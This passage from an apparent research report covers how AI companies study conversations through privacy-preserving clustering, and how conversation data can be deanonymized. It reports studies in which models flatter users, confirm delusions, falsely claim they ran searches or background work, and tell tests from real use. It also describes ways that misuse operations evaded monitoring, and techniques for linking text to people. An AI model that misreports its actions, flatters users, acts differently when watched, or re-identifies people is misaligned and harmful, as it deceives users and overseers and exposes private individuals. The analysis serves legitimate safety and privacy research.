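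Even so, some of the 2026 cases would have been hard for Clio to find at any volume. The group in Yemen split its work into different tasks across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Clio groups different people who are doing the same thing, so it might have put the group's flight simulations with those of drone hobbyists, and its work on position estimates with ordinary robotics. A Russian buyer of restricted military and civilian goods posed a similar problem, because each request for a price or a supplier looked like normal office work.

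On the dating apps, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people who believed they were meeting human beings. According to Anthropic, nobody could have seen the deception from a conversation alone, because the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. Clio could easily have found a large cluster of romantic role-play, but an investigator would also have needed to know what the apps were telling their customers to recognize it as fraud.

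### Forty accounts in 100 million conversations

A hypothetical calculation shows how badly sampling and minimum sizes treat a small operation. Suppose a company's users hold 100 million conversations during a study, and the study samples 250,000 of them, as each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot did. Forty accounts are doing something seriously harmful and hold 1,000 conversations between them. The expected number in the sample is

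$$E = n\,\frac{h}{N} = 250{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 2.5,$$

where $n$ is the size of the sample, $h$ is the number of harmful conversations and $N$ is the number of all conversations. There is about an 8% chance that the sample contains none of them at all.

If the study drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, the operation has practically no chance of appearing as its own cluster. It would need 20,000 conversations, or 500 per account, to average 50 in the sample, and even then almost half of samples would contain fewer than 50. It would need about 25,000 to reach 50 in 95% of samples.

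Requiring each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts makes this even harder. Fifty conversations drawn at random from forty equally active accounts would come from about 29 of them, so a minimum of 30 would remove the cluster more often than not. A minimum above 40 would remove it no matter how active the accounts were. In practice, the two or three harmful conversations in the sample would probably be grouped into a larger cluster on a related subject.

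The fake-news operation in Bangladesh was even smaller than the hypothetical one. One person rotated through 29 accounts and used a script that asked Claude for 15 headlines at a time, so 1,500 headlines would take only 100 requests. If each request was a separate conversation, a sample of one in every 400 conversations would include an average of 0.25 of them.

The threshold of 50 doesn't apply to safety runs, but their sample would still contain only two or three of the harmful conversations. A company could instead process all 100 million conversations, which would cost about $49,000 at the paper's 2024 estimate, and perhaps $90,000 with the omissions noted earlier. Staff time would then be the obstacle, because at an average of 1,000 conversations per cluster, there would be 100,000 titles to read, which would take one person nearly 280 hours at ten seconds each. Staff could sort the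 clusters by Claude's concern ratings and read the most concerning first, but this only helps if Claude can recognize the harm in a single conversation, in which case a classifier could have found it too.

### Covering the gap

Classifiers avoid the sampling problem because they can score every conversation. A classifier that caught only 1% of the 1,000 harmful conversations would still be expected to flag ten, and an investigator may need only one. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with the chikungunya grant application. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention to hide the content.

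A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would produce about 100,000 false alarms from 100 million conversations, compared with at most 1,000 real cases. Classifiers also have deliberate gaps. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers worked on toxins with little interference because the company had built its classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The toxin work could have led to medicines as easily as to poisons.

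Targeted sampling helps by making $N$ smaller. If a filter cut the 100 million conversations to 500,000 and kept all the harmful ones, a sample of 250,000 would include about 500 harmful conversations. Anthropic did something similar with its election filter, and its 30-day sweep narrowed the search by institution. Having a small model answer one yes-or-no question about each of the 100 million conversations would cost roughly $30,000 at 2024 prices, though a keyword search would cost far less. But somebody must know what to look for, which gives up part of Clio's main advantage.

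Investigators can also look for connections between accounts, such as a shared payment card, internet address or pattern of sign-ups. One account in the 2026 report had a randomly generated email address and logged in through proxy servers that a banned network had also used. The account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen customers, one of whom had used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. This method needs little or no access to the text, which matters when a customer's contract prevents the company from keeping any. But operators can replace banned accounts. Alibaba switched to a second pool after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts, and the developer of the virus-research platform was back within days.

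The methods are most useful together. A classifier or an outside tip can identify one of the forty accounts, details the accounts share can help find the other thirty-nine, and a Clio run on those accounts alone can summarize what they were doing. But a company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make profile pictures. Anthropic passed what it knew to the companies behind the other models, much as OpenAI had done with its tip about Kenya.

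## What does it show about the model's own behavior, and how accurate is it?

An analyst can define facets about Claude as easily as about the user. For Maria's conversation, they could ask whether Claude questioned the undeclared shifts, whether it flattered her, or how many times it corrected itself. Studies of this kind have found faults, such as Claude confirming people's delusions. But the percentages in these studies are less certain than Clio's published accuracy figures suggest, because those figures are for topics, not behavior.

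Studying real conversations is worth the effort because models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better in tests they recognize than with users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of tests, and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

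### Support and resistance

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. A model kept the 308,210 that called for judgment, such as those about whether to change careers, and dropped factual ones, such as those about whether a database query was valid. Claude then listed the values that the assistant had expressed in each conversation, or wrote "none". The lists contained 3,307 different values. The most common was "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations.

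A separate question asked how the assistant had responded to the user's values.

| Response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| User expressed no clear values | 35.7% |

Strong resistance was most typical when users wanted something harmful, such as hacking techniques. The category covers both refusals and open disagreement, so the 3.0% figure is not a refusal rate.

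The results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. According to the table, users expressed values in 64.3% of conversations, but when Huang and colleagues had Claude list those values, it found some in only 45.1%. This is probably because the second question covered only values the user had stated outright, while the first also covered strongly implied ones.

When Claude supported a user, it expressed one of the user's values in 20.1% of cases, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is good listening or flattery. They had to sample another 1.5 million conversations to calculate these rates, because Clio's privacy rules allowed comparisons of only two facets at a time and this one involved three.

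Some rare values were more useful to the safety teams than the common ones because they pointed to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. These were undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality", and they mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 each.

### When Claude confirms a delusion

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgments that were not their own, or with actions they might regret. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Finally, Clio clustered descriptions of what had happened in the conversations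 at each level.

Opus rated 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, as severe for "reality distortion potential", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software. In one cluster, Claude told people who believed they were being stalked or watched that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Agreeing with users' existing beliefs was a much more common problem than inventing facts.

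The clusters also revealed a mistake in the ratings that the percentages alone would not have shown. One rating was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but some clusters described users who made Claude call *them* "Master".

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe risk were rated thumbs up more often than average. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations.

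### Unhappy users and replayed conversations

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, judge whether ChatGPT had caused it, and cluster the problems. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, in these conversations as in others. In one, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it could not do the work.

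This method is suited to finding faults that annoy people. It would probably miss many of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues, because the users in them were pleased. It also reveals more than Clio does, because the models wrote an account of each problem conversation and Sheahan published several of these accounts in paraphrase, without direct quotes.

Williams and colleagues used old ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model would behave. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same grader measured how often each kind occurred in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

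Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates range from very rare to fairly common, a correlation this high still leaves room for large individual errors. The worst involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones a company most needs to know about.

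The same grader produced both the forecasts and the results, so their agreement shows that OpenAI can often predict its grader's output. If the grader misses some kind of deception, both numbers will be too low and will still match.

### What the outside teams found

The three teams in Anthropic's 2026 pilot studied conversations from April and May. Stanford has published a full paper, while the Oxford and METR findings below are preliminary and come from Anthropic's August summary.

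Stanford's *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports that 56% of assessable conversations involved consequential work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The user led the collaboration in 72% of conversations, and when something went wrong, users tried to fix it 78.7% of the time. Anthropic's summary says that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks, which leaves out the word "assessable". If 30% of conversations could not be assessed, for example, 56% of the rest would be only 39% of the total.

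The Oxford team is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, users tend to be more positive when Claude is warm, and more likely to push back when Claude refuses or disagrees. The results do not show which causes which. Claude also judged both sides from the same transcript, so if it tends to rate both sides of a friendly exchange as warm, that tendency may explain some of the correlation.

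METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. An earlier note, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), defines the time savings factor as

$$F = \frac{T_{\text{without AI}}}{T_{\text{with AI}}}.$$

In the pilot, Claude had to estimate from the transcript how long the task would have taken without AI, which is the top number in the time-savings factor. The preliminary finding is that newer models save significantly more time than older ones. METR compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. But the correlation would be just as strong if every estimate were too high by the same factor. If Claude doubled every estimate, a task that takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it would get a factor of 4 instead of 2. Such an error would cancel out in a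 comparison of two models, unless people gave the newer model different kinds of tasks that Claude misjudged by a different amount.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations whose topics they already knew. Claude wrote the conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 broad topics. Clio summarized and clustered them without seeing the topics, then assigned each cluster to the topic that fit best. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

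Clio was less accurate, at 84%, on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, which matter most to a safety team. Tamkin and colleagues think this is because some of the harmful categories overlapped and because Claude was evasive both when it wrote the conversations and when it summarized them.

Staff also checked 5,904 assignments of real conversations to clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were slight. For example, a cluster about business case studies included a request to analyze a stock.

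It is fairly easy to tell whether a conversation was about tax, but harder to tell whether Claude was too agreeable, and two careful readers might disagree about that. Anthropic warns that the 2024 paper did not validate facets about the model's behavior or the user's emotions, and that nobody should cite the paper's accuracy figures to support them.

The later studies of behavior ran their own checks. In Huang and colleagues' study, human reviewers found that the value labels matched the conversations 98.8% of the time, although a label like "helpfulness" is hard to dispute when an assistant is trying to help. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may tend to label another Claude's replies with "helpfulness".

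In Sharma and colleagues' study, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" is close enough to match either "mild" or "severe". The small model that did the first screening also discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which would make the reported rates too low.

Errors in the other direction could matter more for the rarest behavior. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study's confidence intervals cover only sampling error, not mistakes like these. Sharma and colleagues say that readers should not treat the results as high-precision estimates.

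### A question that doesn't allow "nothing"

A question that forces an answer can distort a rate. Suppose Claude flatters the user in 200 of 10,000 conversations, or 2%, and an analyst asks, "In what way does the assistant flatter the user?"

Claude has to give an answer for each of the 10,000 conversations. It did not flatter Maria but thanked her for explaining her situation clearly, so its answer for her conversation might be "praises the user's communication". Clio groups the answers into clusters such as "Offer excessive praise for users' questions", with 3,400 conversations, and "Endorse users' plans without challenge", with 2,900. Every conversation, including Maria's, is now in a cluster about flattery. Even if the analyst counts only the second cluster because it sounds more serious, she will report a flattery rate of 29%.

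Now suppose she lets Claude answer "nothing notable". Claude catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly reports flattery in 3% of the other conversations. That gives 180 correct reports and 294 false ones, for a rate of 4.7%. This is still more than twice the true rate, but far closer than 29%. In general, the measured rate is

$$m = sp + f(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the true rate, $s$ is the share of real cases that Claude catches, and $f$ is the share of other conversations in which it reports a fault that isn't there. A question with no way to answer "nothing" pushes $f$ toward 1. If the analyst knows $s$ and $f$, she can work backward to the true rate:

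$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With the numbers above, this gives the correct 2%. But if she believed $f$ was 2% or 4% instead of 3%, she would get 3.1% or 0.9%. To measure $f$ to within one percentage point, people would have to read about 1,100 ordinary conversations, and Clio exists largely to avoid such reading.

### Practicing on the wrong conversations

The pilot teams could read the WildChat conversations they practiced on, but error rates measured on those conversations may not hold for Claude's users. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

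Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of misbehavior linked to longer tasks with tools, such as lying about using a tool, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

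WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. In 3% of them, the user only said hello. An analyst can learn little from this data about whether Claude corrects itself during a long coding session.

### Names, borders and long conversations

Clio's cluster names can also exaggerate. Anthropic reports that Clio may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". Names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical conversation is often milder than the name suggests.

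Cluster sizes are unreliable for a different reason. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters, partly because Claude words its summaries a little differently each time. Clio also merges some clusters that are too small to release, which can put unrelated activities under one name.

About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster per facet. Claude's behavior can also change during a conversation. It may object to a request at first and give in ten messages later, and a single answer has to describe both.

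Conversation length also affects the results when graders check whether something happened at any point. Suppose that Claude pushes back in 2% of its replies, independently each time. It will push back at least once in 2% of conversations with one reply, but in 45% of conversations with thirty. A model whose users have longer conversations will therefore seem more argumentative than one that pushes back in the same share of replies. Williams and colleagues avoided this by grading only the last reply, so their rates are not comparable with those of Sharma and colleagues, who rated whole conversations.

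Answers to questions about the user can now be wrong because messages that look as if a person typed them may come from a model. METR notes that this can happen when people have one coding agent start others. A check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, but a study of users' moods or habits could easily treat a model's messages in such a session as the user's own.

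### Whether it happens, and how often

Showing that a behavior exists takes less evidence than showing how common it is. If a cluster contains fifty conversations described as Claude confirming that someone is being followed, half the descriptions could be wrong and the other half would still show the behavior. This holds only if the question used to produce the descriptions let Claude answer that nothing had happened. Otherwise, all fifty descriptions could be invented. Sharma and colleagues found that some summaries did not perfectly match the conversations, so a surprising cluster is worth checking again.

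To measure how often a behavior occurs, Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories, then clustering to see what each category contains. Sharma and colleagues worked in this order. The classifier still needs its own accuracy check on the behavior being measured, and that check requires a very large sample if the behavior is rare.

Changes in a rate are somewhat easier to measure than the rate itself. A classifier that makes the same errors every month will usually show the correct direction of change, though the size may still be wrong. In the flattery example, if the true rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the measured rate would rise only from 4.7% to 6.5%.

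A real change in the numbers may not come from a change in the model. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe risks became more common. They could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had started to confide in it more, or different people were leaving ratings. OpenAI's replay method can separate these explanations because it gives two models the same conversations. But it tests only the next reply, and the delusions Sharma and colleagues describe mostly grew over many exchanges.

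## Why does removing names not make a conversation anonymous?

Readers can often work out who wrote a conversation even with the names removed, because the details people write about can identify them. If companies published conversations this way, outsiders could check findings like these more easily, but the people who wrote them could be exposed. Since the 1990s, researchers have traced hospital records, web searches and movie ratings back to named people. In 2026, researchers showed that language models can do the same with interviews and forum posts, for a few dollars or less per person.

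### How linkage works

Most of these attacks rely on linkage, matching details in the released data to the same details in a second source that includes names. Suppose a company publishes Maria's conversation about her tax debt after blanking out her husband's name, her hospital and her town. The text still describes a nurse who worked extra night shifts for two years, never declared the pay, and owes 6,400 euros by March 3.

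An attacker starts with details that somebody else might have recorded, such as the job and the night shifts. He then looks for a source that lists those details alongside names, perhaps a roster from the agency that arranged the shifts, and crosses off everyone who doesn't fit. If one person remains, he checks that nothing else in the conversation contradicts the match. He can then attribute the rest of the conversation to Maria, including that her husband doesn't know about the debt.

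Any of these steps can fail. Several nurses may fit the description, or the roster may not include the one who wrote the conversation. A stranger probably couldn't identify Maria, because no public list shows who works extra nights, but a colleague who already knows about her shifts could do so without one.

### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held medical data on about 135,000 employees and their families. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes buying the Cambridge voter list for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the last three also appeared in the medical data.

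The governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of those three in his ZIP code. Anyone with both the voter list and the medical file could therefore pick out his medical record. The match was not quite certain, because a voter list omits people who haven't registered, and one of them could have shared his birth date, sex and ZIP code.

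It is easy to see why so few details are enough. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, counted five ZIP codes on the Cambridge list, two sexes, and 36,500 possible birth dates in a century. That makes 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 voters. If the voters fell evenly across them, the chance that a given voter shared a combination with nobody would be

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{365{,}000}\right)^{54{,}804}\approx 0.86.$$

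The true share would be lower, because voters' ages are not evenly spread over a hundred years.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date was probably unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million. Golle (2006) repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got lower figures that were still a majority, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap between the two 1990 figures, though he suspected that it came partly from the way the 1990 census reported ages by ZIP code.

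An attacker can put a name to a unique record only if a second source also includes that person. Sweeney later tried the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had shared their DNA data. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013), about 579 of them had given all three details, and Sweeney named 241, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

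Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers to appear in at least $k$ records. A publisher can achieve this by making details coarser, such as by giving a year of birth instead of a full date. She assumed that the publisher can tell which details also appear in outside sources. This assumption is reasonable for a birth date, but much less so for things people type.

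### Three months of searches

At the end of July 2006, the internet company AOL posted 21,011,340 web searches from 657,426 accounts for anyone to study. It replaced each account name with a number. World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how easily people could still be recognized. Every search from an account had the same number, so anyone could read three months of one user's searches together.

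The New York Times named one user on its front page on August 9, with a photograph. The World Privacy Forum found another who had pasted part of a password reminder, including their name, into the search box. The other searches under that user's number revealed their phone number, home address, medical problems and doctor. A third user, probably a minor, kept searching for an unusual name, which led to a social media profile with photos and videos.

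A search for somebody's name does not prove who typed it, but the rest of the search history is often enough to identify that person. In an example from the complaint, a teacher who has told a student to research a particular subject could recognize that search in the file, then read everything else the student had looked up.

AOL removed the files after about a week, but other people had already copied them. Two days later, websites were offering tools to search the files by keyword.

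A release of chatbot conversations would have the same weakness if it grouped them by user. Publishing each conversation separately would help, but one conversation can reveal more than dozens of searches. Maria has a reason to explain her job, debt and marriage in one conversation, because Claude writes a better letter when it knows her circumstances.

### Eight movie ratings

In October 2006 Netflix published 100,480,507 movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers, as part of a contest to improve its recommendations. Each entry had a movie, a score from 1 to 5 and a date, but no text that a subscriber had typed. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

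Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two were wrong and the attacker's dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the attacker knew the dates to within three days.

Their method compares what the attacker knows with every record and adds up the similarities. It gives each movie a weight of

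$$w_i=\frac{1}{\log n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of subscribers who rated it. A movie with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The method accepts the best match only if it is well ahead of the runner-up:

$$\frac{S_1-S_2}{\sigma}>1.5,$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two highest scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Otherwise it gives no answer. This matters because Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target might not be there at all. When Narayanan and Shmatikov removed a target's record as a test, the method usually reported correctly that it was missing.

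Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the method on a few dozen people who had rated movies publicly on IMDb. It matched two of them to Netflix records, which scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best candidates. Nobody confirmed the matches, and they call the exercise a proof of concept. The 99% figure measures how distinctive the records were, not how many subscribers a stranger could have named.

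The result also applies to text because people's interests vary as much as their taste in movies. Thousands of users ask a chatbot about Python, and some ask about beekeeping or Portuguese verbs, but perhaps only one asks about all three and a broken harmonium. A coworker who knows about two of these interests may be able to find that user's history. Narayanan and Shmatikov conclude that nobody can list the quasi-identifiers in such data in advance, because each attacker knows different things about each target.

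### Language models as investigators

Earlier attacks needed either structured data to compare or a person willing to read for hours. A language model can read prose, pick out identifying details, search the web and compare the candidates. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), gave a wrong name for 25, and declined to answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

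People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide their identity. Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the 67% figure can't be used to estimate how many forum users someone could identify.

In a second experiment, researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When the system was set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

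People who have written more are much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match users across Reddit communities using only what they said about movies. When they required 90% of matches to be correct, the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one movie in both communities and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In all these matching tests, every person had an account to find. A real attacker often searches for people who are not in the second source, and some of them will resemble somebody who is. Lermen and colleagues express the share of correct answers as

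$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+\pi w+(1-\pi)f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of targets who are in the second source, $t$ is the share of those whom the attacker names correctly, $w$ is the share of those whom the attacker names wrongly, and $f$ is the share of absent targets for whom the attacker names somebody anyway. Suppose $t$ is 50% and both $w$ and $f$ are 0.5%. If every target is in the source, 99% of the answers are right. If only one in a hundred is, half of the answers are wrong.

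Lermen and colleagues estimate that on another Reddit task, their system could still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is shaky because the test included only 5,000 targets without a match. To reach 90% precision at those odds, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million such targets, and 5,000 is far too few to measure such a low rate.

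### The interviewed scientists

Anthropic Interviewer is a tool that has Claude interview people about a subject. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 of the tool's interviews about using AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. These interviews are a more realistic test than Hacker News because the participants had not posted their names alongside their words.

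Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who had described published work and used language models with web search to trace six of them to particular publications. Some of these were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

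Lermen and colleagues selected 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research. Their agent named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names correct. In both studies, the researchers had to judge the matches themselves because Anthropic has not published the participants' identities. The success rates of 25% and 27% also apply only to the scientists who seemed traceable. Of all 125 scientists, the two studies identified or linked about 5% and 7%.

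Being identified could hurt these people. Li notes that some had criticized their collaborators, admitted doubts about their technical skills, or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might not allow.

Li told Anthropic about her findings the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the interviewer had assured participants from the general workforce that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them, and a person who agreed to publication could still take this assurance as a promise of anonymity.

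Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. For interviews completed since March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses, depending on the choices participants make during the session. It may also combine the responses with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude.

Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 apparent matches (3.4%). In most cases, they required the model to name the same person in at least three of four attempts before counting a match. A model can repeat a mistake, so some of the 43 may be wrong. The method may also have missed people.

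To measure success properly, Wen and Li had a model write 822 imitation interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best setups named between 47.0% and 48.3% of these people. Three models named between 15% and 28% without using the web, relying only on what they had learned in training.

The gap between 48% and 3.4% is partly due to the choice of people, many of whom were journalists, filmmakers or company founders who had a lot written about them online. The instructions also told the model to include as many personal details as it naturally could. Occupation mattered even within this group. Averaged across setups, the models named 51% of the professors with high confidence, but only 6% of the actors. A professor's field, university and publications are all online and identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest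 of the cast.

### Software that removes personal details

Companies often run a program over conversations to mask private details before studying them. One program of this kind is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download. It looks for eight types of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. AiNews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* reports that in OpenAI's own tests on a standard benchmark, the filter found 98.04% of the private details, and 94.04% of what it masked was private.

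At a miss rate of 2%, a conversation with ten personal details would have an 18% chance of keeping at least one, if the filter missed details independently of one another. The filter can do much worse on unfamiliar text. In another of OpenAI's tests, its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 54%, and rose to 96% after the company trained it on a small amount of similar text. The filter may also do worse on uncommon names and on languages other than English.

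Even a perfect filter of this kind would not hide Maria's identity. It would remove Paul's name and the date March 3, but none of the eight types covers her job, her employer, the undeclared shifts or the size of her debt. OpenAI says the filter is not an anonymization tool.

Wen and Li tested several ways of protecting text on 143 of their imitation interviews. The first was Presidio, a Microsoft program that masks names of people, places and the like. They note that public conversation datasets, including WildChat, commonly rely on this kind of masking. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already traced to the right person, so the success rates in the table start high. The average covers 12 setups, one of which had no web search.

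| Treatment | Text changed | Average success | Best model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask names and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Remove passages likely to identify the person | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking names did little because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a role, a project and a span of years mentioned together. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the risky passages. False details worked about as well, although several models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcript errors and still identified the right person. False details also make the interviews less useful to researchers, who can no longer tell which statements are true.

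The figures for paraphrasing are relevant to OpenAI's study of unhappy users, which published paraphrased accounts of individual ChatGPT conversations. Paraphrasing helps, but it does not remove an unusual set of facts that could identify someone. The published accounts are much shorter than an interview, though, so they give an attacker less information.

Model developers can also train their models to refuse to identify people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this will stop determined attackers, because much of the work of identifying someone is summarizing, searching and ranking, which are common requests. Several of the best models in Wen and Li's tests are free to download, so no company can monitor how people use them.

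### Were these releases just badly protected?

Some privacy experts think the famous cases prove less than people claim. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, a response to Sweeney's work on the genome volunteers, argues that her results don't discredit de-identification in general. Khaled El Emam and colleagues made a related argument in a 2011 review of attacks on health data, which found that most successful attacks were on data that nobody had protected to existing standards.

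This reply is largely right for tables with a few known columns. Golle found that the combination of ZIP code, sex and full birth date was unique for 63.3% of Americans. That figure fell to 4.2% when the birth date included only the month and year, and to 0.2% with only the year. Massachusetts could have protected most people from Sweeney's attack by publishing less precise birth dates. AOL did little more than replace account names with numbers, and Anthropic says it never meant its redaction as a safeguard.

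The reply works less well for the Netflix data. Making the dates less precise would not have been enough, because an attacker with no dates could still single out 84% of subscribers. The attacker needed to know eight of a subscriber's ratings for movies outside the 500 most popular, and two of those could be wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that Netflix could not have altered the ratings enough to stop the attack without making them useless for the contest.

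Conversations are more like the Netflix ratings than the hospital table, because each contains a few details out of an enormous number of possible ones. Wen and Li also tested protections well beyond common practice, and the best model still traced more than half of the interviews. The criticism that researchers only attack careless releases therefore doesn't apply to this study, though its result only covers people who are already easy to find online.

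For everyone else, the best evidence is the 3.4% from the real interviews, which suggests that a stranger with a web search would fail to identify most people. None of these studies tested an attacker who knows the person. A colleague, a relative or a former partner could recognize someone from details that were never online, and may have more reason to look.

The risk from strangers is also growing. Given web search and the same 143 unprotected interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42.0% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The two models differ in more than age, but anyone who publishes conversations has to allow for later models being used to identify the people in them.

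## How can totals and minimum group sizes still expose a person?

Even if a company publishes only totals and no text, readers may still be able to learn something about one person. They can subtract one total from another to isolate a single person. If everyone in a group shares a secret, anyone who knows that a person is in the group also learns that person's secret. With enough accurate totals about the same people, a computer can work out the individual records. A minimum group size does little to prevent any of this because it applies to each total separately.

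### The agencies' rules

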